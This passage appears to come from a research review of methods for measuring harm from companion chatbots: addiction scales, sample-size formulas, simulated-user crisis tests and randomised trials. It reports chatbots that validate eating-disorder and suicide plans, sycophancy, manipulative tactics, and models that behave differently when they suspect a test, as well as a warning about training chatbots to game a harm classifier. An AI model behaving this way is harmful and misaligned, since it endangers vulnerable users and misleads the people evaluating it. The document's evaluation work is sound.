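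*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that several questionnaires combine different things in one score. One combined difficulty stopping, seeing ChatGPT as "an intimate friend" and preferring it as a source of information. Another study borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. Most scales took their criteria from research on behavioural addictions, so they tend to assume that heavy chatbot use works like gambling or gaming instead of testing whether it does.

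*People are not becoming “AIholic”* identifies at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. It argues that nobody should call heavy use an addiction without convincing evidence of impaired control, distress and damage to daily life, and that existing research does not provide such evidence. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* likewise finds that the evidence does not establish dependence on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

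When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. But people also feel grief and anger when a friend dies. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, suggests a way to tell a harmful bond from a strong one. Researchers would test whether difficulty adapting to changes in one AI relationship predicts lasting distress or disruption, beyond what general dependence on AI predicts.

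The evidence for chatbot addiction is weak so far. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical records on chatbot engagement and dependence as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. The cut-offs for dependence are also doubtful. Diel and colleagues cite a questionnaire that put 76% of 1,000 users in the range of light to moderate dependence, too many to help a company find the few who are in trouble. A study before release doesn't need to settle whether users are addicted, but it should measure damage to daily life separately, through lost sleep, missed work and failed attempts to cut down.

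Dependence scores are useful candidates for surrogate outcomes because they can change within weeks. A good surrogate must predict the harm, and the harm must also change when a product changes the surrogate. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial, patients taking one of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

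It is uncertain whether dependence on chatbots even predicts later harm. In a study summarised by Diel and colleagues, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. If distress causes dependence and not the reverse, a feature that lowers dependence scores could leave teenagers just as depressed. Two surveys can't establish which causes which, and dependence could still lead to other harms, such as distress when a company withdraws the chatbot. A rise in dependence scores is a good reason to extend a study, but an unchanged score is weak evidence of safety.

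To validate a surrogate, researchers would need several trials with long follow-up. They could then check whether the features that raised dependence most in the first month also did the most harm after a year or two.

### The sample size formula

For a trial that compares the average scores of two equal groups, the standard formula is

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the true difference between the group averages, in SDs. The 2 is there because chance affects both averages. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate: a result counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The 0.84 sets the statistical power at 80%. If the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, 80% of such trials will get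 a significant result.

For d = 0.2 SD, the formula gives 15.68 / 0.04 = 392 people per group. For d = 0.1, it gives 1,568, since halving the effect quadruples the number. Detecting the 0.060 SD effect found in the six-week Facebook trial would take about 4,360 people per group. To raise the power to 90%, researchers replace 0.84 with 1.28, and the number needed for d = 0.1 rises to about 2,100.

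An effect of 0.1 SD is small for an individual. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the SD on the 8-question UCLA scale was 0.77 points, so an effect of 0.1 SD is roughly equivalent to six in ten people changing one of their eight answers from "sometimes" to "often".

Researchers can reduce the number by measuring everyone before the trial and adjusting for the result. People differ a lot in how lonely they usually are, and starting scores account for much of the difference in final scores. If r is the correlation between the two scores, the formula becomes

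n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − r²) / d².

With Russell's one-year correlation of 0.73, the factor (1 − r²) is 0.47. The trial then needs about 183 people per group instead of 392 to detect an effect of 0.2 SD, or 732 instead of 1,568 to detect 0.1 SD. Scores are more stable over shorter periods. In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, the coefficient linking starting and final loneliness was 0.88. If the correlation is about the same, a four-week trial needs about 354 people per group to detect 0.1 SD.

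These numbers refer to people who finish the study. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. At that rate, a trial that needs 1,568 people per group would have to recruit about 4,060 per group. Recruiting more people restores statistical power, but the comparison can still be biased, because those who drop out may be the ones the chatbot affected most.

A trial that gives a chatbot to whole schools or friendship groups also needs more people, because members of a group resemble one another, so each adds less information. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. With 50 students per school and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.98, and a required sample of 1,568 people becomes about 3,105.

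### Why small shifts matter

If loneliness scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 2.28% of people are more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average. If a chatbot makes everyone 0.1 SD lonelier, 2.87% of people will be above that point. The difference is about 0.6 percentage points, or about 6 million more very lonely people per billion users.

The figure depends on the assumption that everyone shifts equally. Suppose instead that a chatbot makes one user in ten lonelier by 1 SD and has no effect on the rest. The average still rises by 0.1 SD, but the share above the threshold rises to 3.63%, which is about 13.6 million more people per billion. If the chatbot affects only people who were not already lonely, the increase could be close to zero.

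Counting the very lonely people directly takes a much larger trial, because a yes-or-no outcome discards most of the information in each score. Researchers would need about 11,000 people per group to detect a rise in the share of very lonely people from 2.28% to 2.87%, compared with 1,568 to detect the shift in the average. A practical trial would use the average as its main outcome and also report the share of people above the threshold, with a margin of error.

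### Rare harms

When a study finds no cases of a harm, researchers can use the rule of three to calculate how common it could still be. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p close to 3/n, the upper limit of the risk with 95% confidence. A study of 3,000 people with no cases of delusions is therefore still compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000, or 1.2 million people among 1.2 billion users. To rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000, a study would need to find no cases among 300,000 people, using methods that could recognise a case if one occurred.

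Most severe harms also occur without chatbots, so a trial has to detect an increase. For a risk that rises from p₁ to p₂, the formula is

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a doubling in the rate of a harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 people per group. If the rate doubles from 1 in 100,000, it takes about 2.35 million per group. In both cases, researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. The statistical power of a study of a rare harm depends on the number of cases, and a small study will have very few.

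A company with a billion users could put 4.7 million of them in a trial, but it couldn't interview them all. It could instead have software scan their conversations for warning signs. Diel and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifiers found signs of severe mental distress in about 0.15% of ChatGPT users. At that rate, a trial would need about 15,600 people per group to detect a doubling and about 1.1 million per group to detect a 10% increase. However, these signs are another surrogate outcome. If a warmer chatbot encourages people to confide more, the classifiers will flag more distress even if distress hasn't increased.

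### Testing whether a harm is small enough

A result of "no significant effect" does not show that a chatbot is safe. Suppose a company gives 100 people a new version and 100 people the old one, and the new version actually increases loneliness by 0.2 SD. A trial of this size has a 71% chance of finding no significant effect, which the company could then truthfully report. If the estimated increase were 0.05 SD, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.23 to 0.33, which includes both a useful benefit and a serious harm.

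A non-inferiority test is a better method. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin, the largest harm they are willing to accept. They judge the new version acceptable only if the whole confidence interval is below that margin. With a margin of 0.1 SD, the new version fails in the trial of 200 people. With 1,568 people per group and an estimate of 0.02, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.09, so the new version would pass. An equivalence test also sets a lower limit, to show that two versions have nearly the same effect, but the upper limit is usually enough for a question about harm.

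If the new version has no effect, the number of people needed comes from the original formula, with the margin in place of d. For a margin of 0.1 SD, that is 1,568 per group. If the new version actually causes a harm of 0.03 SD, the distance to the margin shrinks to 0.07 SD and the number rises to 3,200 per group. In a very large trial, a harm can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, for example if its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08 SD.

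Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be, but the calculation for very lonely people shows what a given margin would allow. If everyone shifts equally, a margin of 0.1 SD allows up to about 6 million more very lonely people per billion users. A margin of 0.05 SD allows up to about 2.8 million more and requires 6,272 people per group. Ten updates could each add just under 0.05 SD, or almost 0.5 SD in all, so the company should compare each update with the holdout group's old version, not with the previous update.

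A non-inferiority test is easier to pass when a study is done carelessly, because the two groups' results look more alike if participants ignore their assigned chatbot or the questionnaires miss the harm. Low use has the same effect. Fang and colleagues asked participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.3 minutes. A new version that passed at that level of use could still harm someone who talks to it for three hours a night.

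## Tests with simulated users before people are exposed

A trial of 1,000 people would include very few in a suicidal crisis, and no ethics board would let researchers give them a chatbot suspected of making the crisis worse. Researchers can instead have a language model play the person in crisis. They can then run hundreds of conversations with any version of any chatbot, and no one is harmed if it replies badly.

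### How such a test works

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the companion app Replika with nine invented users, or personas. Language models drafted descriptions of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and of an incel (a member of an online community of men who blame women for rejecting them). A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable drafts. As a further check, the model playing each persona filled in standard questionnaires for its condition and scored in the severe or clinical range.

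Each persona began with small talk about childhood, work and hobbies, because an app may treat a new account differently from an established one. It then went through four scenarios specific to its condition, such as a pledge to restrict food, and five that all personas shared, such as disclosing financial details. In each scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the persona's messages for up to 15 turns, responding to Replika's latest reply. Another program scored how well each message fit the persona and the scenario, and sent poor fits back to be rewritten.

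Finally, GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or harmless and marked 15.2% as harmful. Most of the harm came from agreement rather than hostility. Replika supported or echoed the persona in 90.9% of its replies. When a persona had just announced something dangerous, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. For example, when one persona felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to help it keep to the plan. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful.

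A company can run the same scenarios on each new version before releasing it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers, with and without an added instruction that the user was 13 to 17 and that safety came first. With the instruction, the failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

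### Crisis conversations in different products

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared six products, including three characters on Character.AI. The six personas ranged from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, and each was tested at two stages of a crisis, first with passing thoughts of suicide and then with an explicit plan. The researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations for every combination, 960 in all, and used GPT-5.4 to check them for nine kinds of harmful behaviour.

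Character.AI's "therapist" showed five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 92.5% of its conversations, Grok 4.3 in 82.5% and Replika in 76.7%. The figures were 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 may favour a model from its own company, OpenAI, but that wouldn't explain why Claude did best. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, so it would have scored quite well on a test that checked only whether a chatbot notices a crisis.

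*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 documented cases of severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 varied the user's age, sex, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios, each worsening through three to five clinical stages. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply from four models improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference. Of the replies that weren't neutral, 47.9% made things worse at the first stage and 34.6% at the fourth, so the models handled open crises better than early signs.

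Hindsight may explain part of that result. GPT-5-mini received a description of each scenario that included its bad ending. In one, a young child calls the chatbot her secret best friend and is delighted that it remembers her puppy's name. A friendly answer looks more harmful if the description given to the rater ends with her severely dependent on the chatbot.

GPT-5 had also written all the users' messages in advance, so every model received the same messages. This made the comparison fair, but the user got worse even if the chatbot's advice was excellent. As a compromise, Mock and colleagues had a simulated teenager react to the chatbot until the chatbot suggested, for example, telling a parent. They then copied the conversation and had the teenager agree in one copy and refuse in the other. Refusal raised the failure rate for emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the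 safety instruction and by 1.6 points with it.

| Study | Simulated users | Turns | Products | Size | Check on the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and Lomidze | 9 personas, 25 scenarios | Up to 15 per scenario | Replika and Character.AI | 3,260 replies | Researchers labelled 250 Replika exchanges by hand; the model agreed on 86.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 6 personas, 2 crisis stages | 20 | 8 configurations of 6 products | 960 conversations | Six experts reviewed the definitions, not the ratings |
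| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 2,160 scenarios from 18 cases | About 18 on average | 4 models | 157,054 replies | No validation against clinicians' ratings |
| Mock and colleagues | 106 scenarios in 983 variants | Up to 20 | 18 chatbots | 32,555 conversations | Ten clinicians rated 30 conversations; the model matched their majority on 91% of judgements |

### Errors by raters and simulated users

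The agreement figures in the table are less impressive than they look. If about 15% of the replies that Juneja and Lomidze labelled by hand were harmful, a rater that labelled every reply harmless would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. Most of the judgements in Mock and colleagues' check concerned whether a safety criterion applied to a conversation. On the 58 where one did apply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

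Only four of the six experts in Liao and colleagues' review accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", and the researchers revised their definitions afterwards. In companion apps, substituting professional care increased more than any other behaviour when users moved from thoughts of suicide to a plan, from about 2 to nearly 6 instances per conversation.

The percentages also depend on how researchers count. Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of its conversations, but five or more in only 10%. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine variants, so their 43.3% is not the chance that a teenager's conversation goes wrong. Differences between versions scored under the same rule are more informative than any single score.

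Simulated users have improved, but they still differ from real ones in some ways. In early versions of a test described in *VERA-MH* (2026), the simulated users wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated the new simulator more authentic than the alternatives. Clinicians also found most of Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers realistic, but no teenagers checked them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes its 30 simulated user profiles as approximations that are not calibrated to real patients.

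Using several simulators doesn't solve this problem, because they may all share the same faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) recommends checking simulators against human conversations, and using one set of conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it.

### From a bad reply to a harmed person

Even with perfect raters and realistic personas, these tests measure only the chatbot's behaviour, not its effects on relationships, because simulated users have no partners or friends. A language model playing the user could fill in a loneliness questionnaire after 20 turns, but its answers would reflect the persona's description and the model's predictions about similar people.

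The amount of harm that bad replies cause depends on three quantities:

extra harm per user = P(situation) × P(bad reply in that situation) × (P(harm after a bad reply) − P(harm after a good reply)).

Simulated users can help estimate only how often a bad reply occurs, not how much harm it does. Conversation logs can show how common the situation is. For instance, if 0.15% of 1.2 billion users show signs of severe distress, as OpenAI's classifiers suggest, that is 1.8 million people. If 10% of them, or 180,000, got a bad reply, 1,800 people would be harmed if the reply raised the risk of serious harm by 1 in 100, but only 18 if it raised the risk by 1 in 10,000.

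Some replies need fixing whichever figure is right. When the simulated widow in Liao and colleagues' test announced that she was about to act on her plan, Replika in effect wished her good night. A company should fix that at once, since a better reply has almost no downside and no clinician would defend the original. Replies that offer companionship are harder to judge, because a warm reply to a lonely person might comfort her or keep her from calling a friend. Counting warmth as a failure in a scoring guide means assuming that it does harm.

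Some evidence suggests that counting a chatbot's bad replies can be a misleading way to judge its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. Others talked with a version that had a hidden goal but no such instructions. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained manipulative tactics, against 8.8% of the second's. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how many people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

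A benchmark that counted these tactics would have rated the first version more than three times as bad. The experiments don't prove that the tactics are harmless, and in the financial experiments the manipulative version strengthened the existing beliefs of more people. The experiments also measured opinions and small decisions, not loneliness. Simulated conversations in the same study contained more manipulative tactics than real ones, so the simulation would also have been wrong about the replies.

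In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to count how often chatbots showed 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings. They then randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version that scored high or one that scored low. People rated the high-scoring version as more human-like, at 4.0 against 3.25 on a five-point scale. The score predicted what people perceived, but seeing a chatbot as human-like follows much more directly from its behaviour than being lonelier six months later does.

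### A study to link scores with outcomes

A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome, so researchers need to show that versions with worse scores do more harm. Suppose a company prepares 30 versions of a chatbot, all safe enough to release, that differ in how warm they are, how readily they agree and how often they encourage users to see friends. The company could create them with different instructions or with steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Researchers would use simulated users to score every version and publish their predictions before any person used one.

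They would then randomly assign 500 people to each version, measure loneliness and hours spent with other people after four weeks and again after six months, and fit the equation

effect of version k = a + b × (score of version k) + error.

If a higher score means worse behaviour, b should be positive for loneliness. The equation should also predict the effects of new versions the researchers did not use to fit it. They should check separately whether it works for people who were already lonely, and later for teenagers, because a score might predict the average adult's loneliness but not theirs.

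The number of versions limits such a study more than the number of people does. Two versions, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, can differ in many ways besides the score. Even if the researchers knew each effect exactly, the correlation between score and effect would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant with 12 versions, or about 0.36 with 30. If loneliness is as stable as in Fang and colleagues' trial, 500 people per version would keep the chance error in each four-week average to about 0.02 SD. With 30 versions, 15,000 people would need to complete the study.

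This design can't validate scores for suicidal crises, since researchers may not deliberately give people in crisis a bad version of a chatbot. They could instead ask clinicians to rate real crisis conversations, with the users' consent, and check whether people who received worse replies were less likely to seek help afterwards. But a chatbot may also give worse replies to people who are in a worse state, which would confound the comparison.

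A valid score can also stop being valid once chatbots are trained on it. Juneja and Lomidze suggest training chatbots with their harm classifier by penalising the replies it marks as harmful. That might make the chatbots safer, but they could also learn to avoid the classifier's labels without becoming any better for users. A company that trains on one set of scenarios should test on another, with a different rater.

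### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot may also score well because it has recognised the test and behaves better than it would with a real user. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots. On hazardous tasks where researchers could read the models' reasoning, that reasoning suggested that the models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which they kept acting on new information. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not.

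If the suspicion caused that difference, and the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, the measured unsafe rate would be 36% instead of 39%, a small error. If it always suspected one, the measured rate would be 24%, which is much too favourable. But the suspicion may not be the cause. A task that looks artificial may also be more obviously dangerous, and so easier to refuse. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. The GPT models revealed their reasoning too rarely for the researchers to tell how often these models suspected a test.

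These rates may not apply to conversations about loneliness or suicide, where a simulated user's perfect paragraphs could reveal that the conversation is a test. Liao and colleagues and Juneja and Lomidze used the public versions of the products, which probably makes a test harder to detect. A company could also randomly vary how artificial the simulated messages look, while keeping the facts and the level of risk the same. If the chatbot fails more often when the messages look real, its ordinary test score is too favourable.

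## Randomised trials that assign people to use a chatbot

Unlike simulated conversations, a trial with human participants can show whether talking to a chatbot for a month makes people lonelier. Most trials that lasted two weeks or more found little or no change in loneliness or general well-being. Some found changes in whom people want to confide in and how satisfying they find other people's company. How far these results apply to chatbot users in general depends on who took part and what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

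### The two versions of the MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic participants liked). One personal prompt asked the chatbot to help participants reflect on what they were most grateful for. Participants chatted for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

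Every group in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare different ways of using it but could not compare using it with not using it. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and had slightly less contact with other people, but the researchers noted that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

In the first version of their analysis, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues adjusted for how many minutes a day each person used the chatbot. They found that people who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on the four-point loneliness scale than people who typed. People who used a voice were also less dependent on the chatbot. The October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of the conditions.

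Adjusting for minutes of use can create a difference between conditions where none exists. Adjusting for something measured before randomisation, such as starting loneliness, is safe because the assignment cannot have changed it. But people chose their daily minutes after they knew their condition, and the condition affected their use, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one.

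Suppose half the people in each group have a bad month, perhaps because of a break-up. A bad month raises their loneliness from 2.0 to 2.6 and their chatbot use by two minutes a day. Giving the chatbot a voice also adds two minutes a day but has no effect on loneliness.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Good month | 4 minutes, loneliness 2.0 | 6 minutes, loneliness 2.0 |
| Bad month | 6 minutes, loneliness 2.6 | 8 minutes, loneliness 2.6 |

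Both groups average 2.3 for loneliness, so a simple comparison correctly shows no effect. Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot means comparing people who used it for the same amount of time. At six minutes a day, all the text users are having a bad month and all the voice users are having a good one, so voice seems to reduce loneliness by 0.6 points.

In a linear regression, the two estimates are related by

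unadjusted difference = adjusted difference + (loneliness per extra minute) × (extra minutes).

The coefficient for time in the March version is 0.03. If that means 0.03 points per daily minute, the unadjusted difference is about −0.03 + 0.03 × 1.81 = 0.02 for the engaging voice and −0.04 + 0.03 × 1.21 = 0.00 for the neutral voice. The voices then have no apparent benefit, which fits the revised result.

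The adjusted figure would also be the wrong one for deciding whether to release a chatbot. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking longer, adjusting for time removes that harm from the estimate.

Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their condition. But participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes a day, so the link could arise because people whose evenings had become empty had more time to chat. Random assignment to a voice did increase use by up to 1.8 minutes a day. Even if each extra daily minute raised loneliness by 0.03 points, though, the total increase would be only about 0.05 points, too little to detect reliably with some 330 people per group. Researchers would need to randomly assign different amounts of use, such as 5 and 45 minutes a day, to test whether heavy use does harm.

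The topics did affect whether participants would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined this preference in the same participants. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With free choice of topic, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and with non-personal topics they were negligible. Participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, so an existing preference for confiding in AI can't explain the differences. But participants only reported their preferences, and nobody checked whether they later confided less in their friends.

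### Setting a dose of friendliness

Fang and colleagues' trial tested only one level of engaging voice, which differed from the neutral voice in wording as well as tone. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, used steering vectors to vary friendliness in measured steps.

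As a language model reads and writes, it represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took about 16,000 examples that paired a reply seeking a relationship with the user (through jokes, claims of feelings and interest in the user's life, for example) with a reply that avoided one. They then trained a vector, another list of numbers, so that adding it to the activations made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During the trial, they changed the activations at one layer of the model from h to

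h′ = h + λv,

where v is the vector and λ is the dose. They used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaved normally.

Giving the chatbot a written instruction to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but users can override such instructions. In simulated conversations where users asked for a different style halfway through, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose. However, the model's average sycophancy score also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects of friendliness may be effects of flattery.

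In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people at each dose. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or government policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to it in one session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

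The effect of the dose was curved. People found the chatbot most engaging, and became most attached to it, at λ = 0.5, and they liked it less at λ = 1. The researchers described this with the equation

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³,

where b₁ is positive and b₂ and b₃ are negative. For a small positive λ the first term dominates and the outcome rises, but the squared and cubed terms grow faster and eventually pull it down. A company that compared only λ = 0 with λ = 1 could therefore underestimate what a moderately friendly version does. That would be a serious mistake, because the median model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, not far from the peak.

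People's enjoyment declined while their attachment grew. In the first conversation, participants rated the friendly versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over time, and grew faster with the friendly versions. The friendly versions also increased people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points compared with the cold ones.

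Most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be what people feel when any daily routine ends. The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, or about 4 in every 100. These cases are far milder than addiction, since the classification depends only on whether a person's ratings rose or fell over four weeks.

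Friendliness had no detectable effect on psychological health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores, with higher scores better. The difference between friendly and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Because these intervals are narrow, this is much stronger evidence of little or no effect than a null result from a small trial. With a margin of 0.1 SD, the friendly versions would pass a non-inferiority test against the cold ones on both scores.

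But they would pass only when compared with other chatbots. The closest group to a no-chatbot control was people who used the chatbot once, and people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Compared with that group, people who discussed emotional topics for a month had about the same emotional health, and people who discussed policy had slightly better emotional health. It's hard to see why discussing policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health, which is a reason to be wary of the comparison. Within the randomised trial, people who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed policy.

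Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory did not change their psychological health or how much they liked the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026), another trial over several sessions, found no significant effect of memory on people's regret about what they had shared or on how competent the chatbot seemed. These results are mildly reassuring for a company about to add memory to its product, but a chatbot has much less to remember after a month of short chats than after several years of people confiding in it.

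### Word games, journals and strangers

Some smaller trials included groups without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They surveyed participants at the start and after each week about loneliness, social health and relationships, and found no significant differences between the two groups. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

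Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the average results hide a process involving how human-like Replika seems to its users. People with a stronger desire for social connection saw Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships. But the trial randomly assigned only whether people used Replika or played word games, not how human-like Replika seemed to them, so other differences between people could explain the link. The measure of impact also did not separate benefit from harm, so someone who said Replika had helped their friendships could get the same score as someone who said it had damaged theirs.

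A major worry about chatbots is that they replace contact with other people. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a preregistered trial of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI friend named Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

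Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either partner, so the amount of conversation doesn't explain the difference. Neither does empathy, since UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam expressed more of it than the human partners did. Li suspects that students also need to give support, and they were more likely to support a human partner in return. A plainer explanation may be that a fellow student can become a friend, as pairs of students were the most likely to keep up the routine after the trial.

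Chatting with Sam lifted students' mood more than journaling did, and the researchers warn against concluding that chatbots make people lonelier. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. One of its experiments measured loneliness just before and just after 15 minutes with a chatbot, a person, YouTube or nothing to do. Relief just after a chat may not last two weeks. The randomisation was also flawed, because people who could not be matched with a human partner within a minute went to a chatbot posing as a person. Those who took part at quiet times therefore had a higher chance of getting the chatbot.

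### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged its users, or no AI task. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. OpenAI had not run a similar trial before releasing its sycophantic update in April 2025.

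By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to their close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 SD. They did not spend less time with others. The loss of satisfaction was associated with a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by other humans. People who have grown used to a chatbot that never asks awkward questions may find friends who do ask them less understanding.

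The result on satisfaction needs replication. The researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory outcome, and the sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself). The group without AI did not take the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so it isn't clear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The neutral chatbot was also unlike most products, because a second step removed any validating language from its replies.

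Another of their experiments shows why a test based on users' preferences would miss these effects. After short conversations with all three chatbots, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

### Adverse events in trials of therapy chatbots

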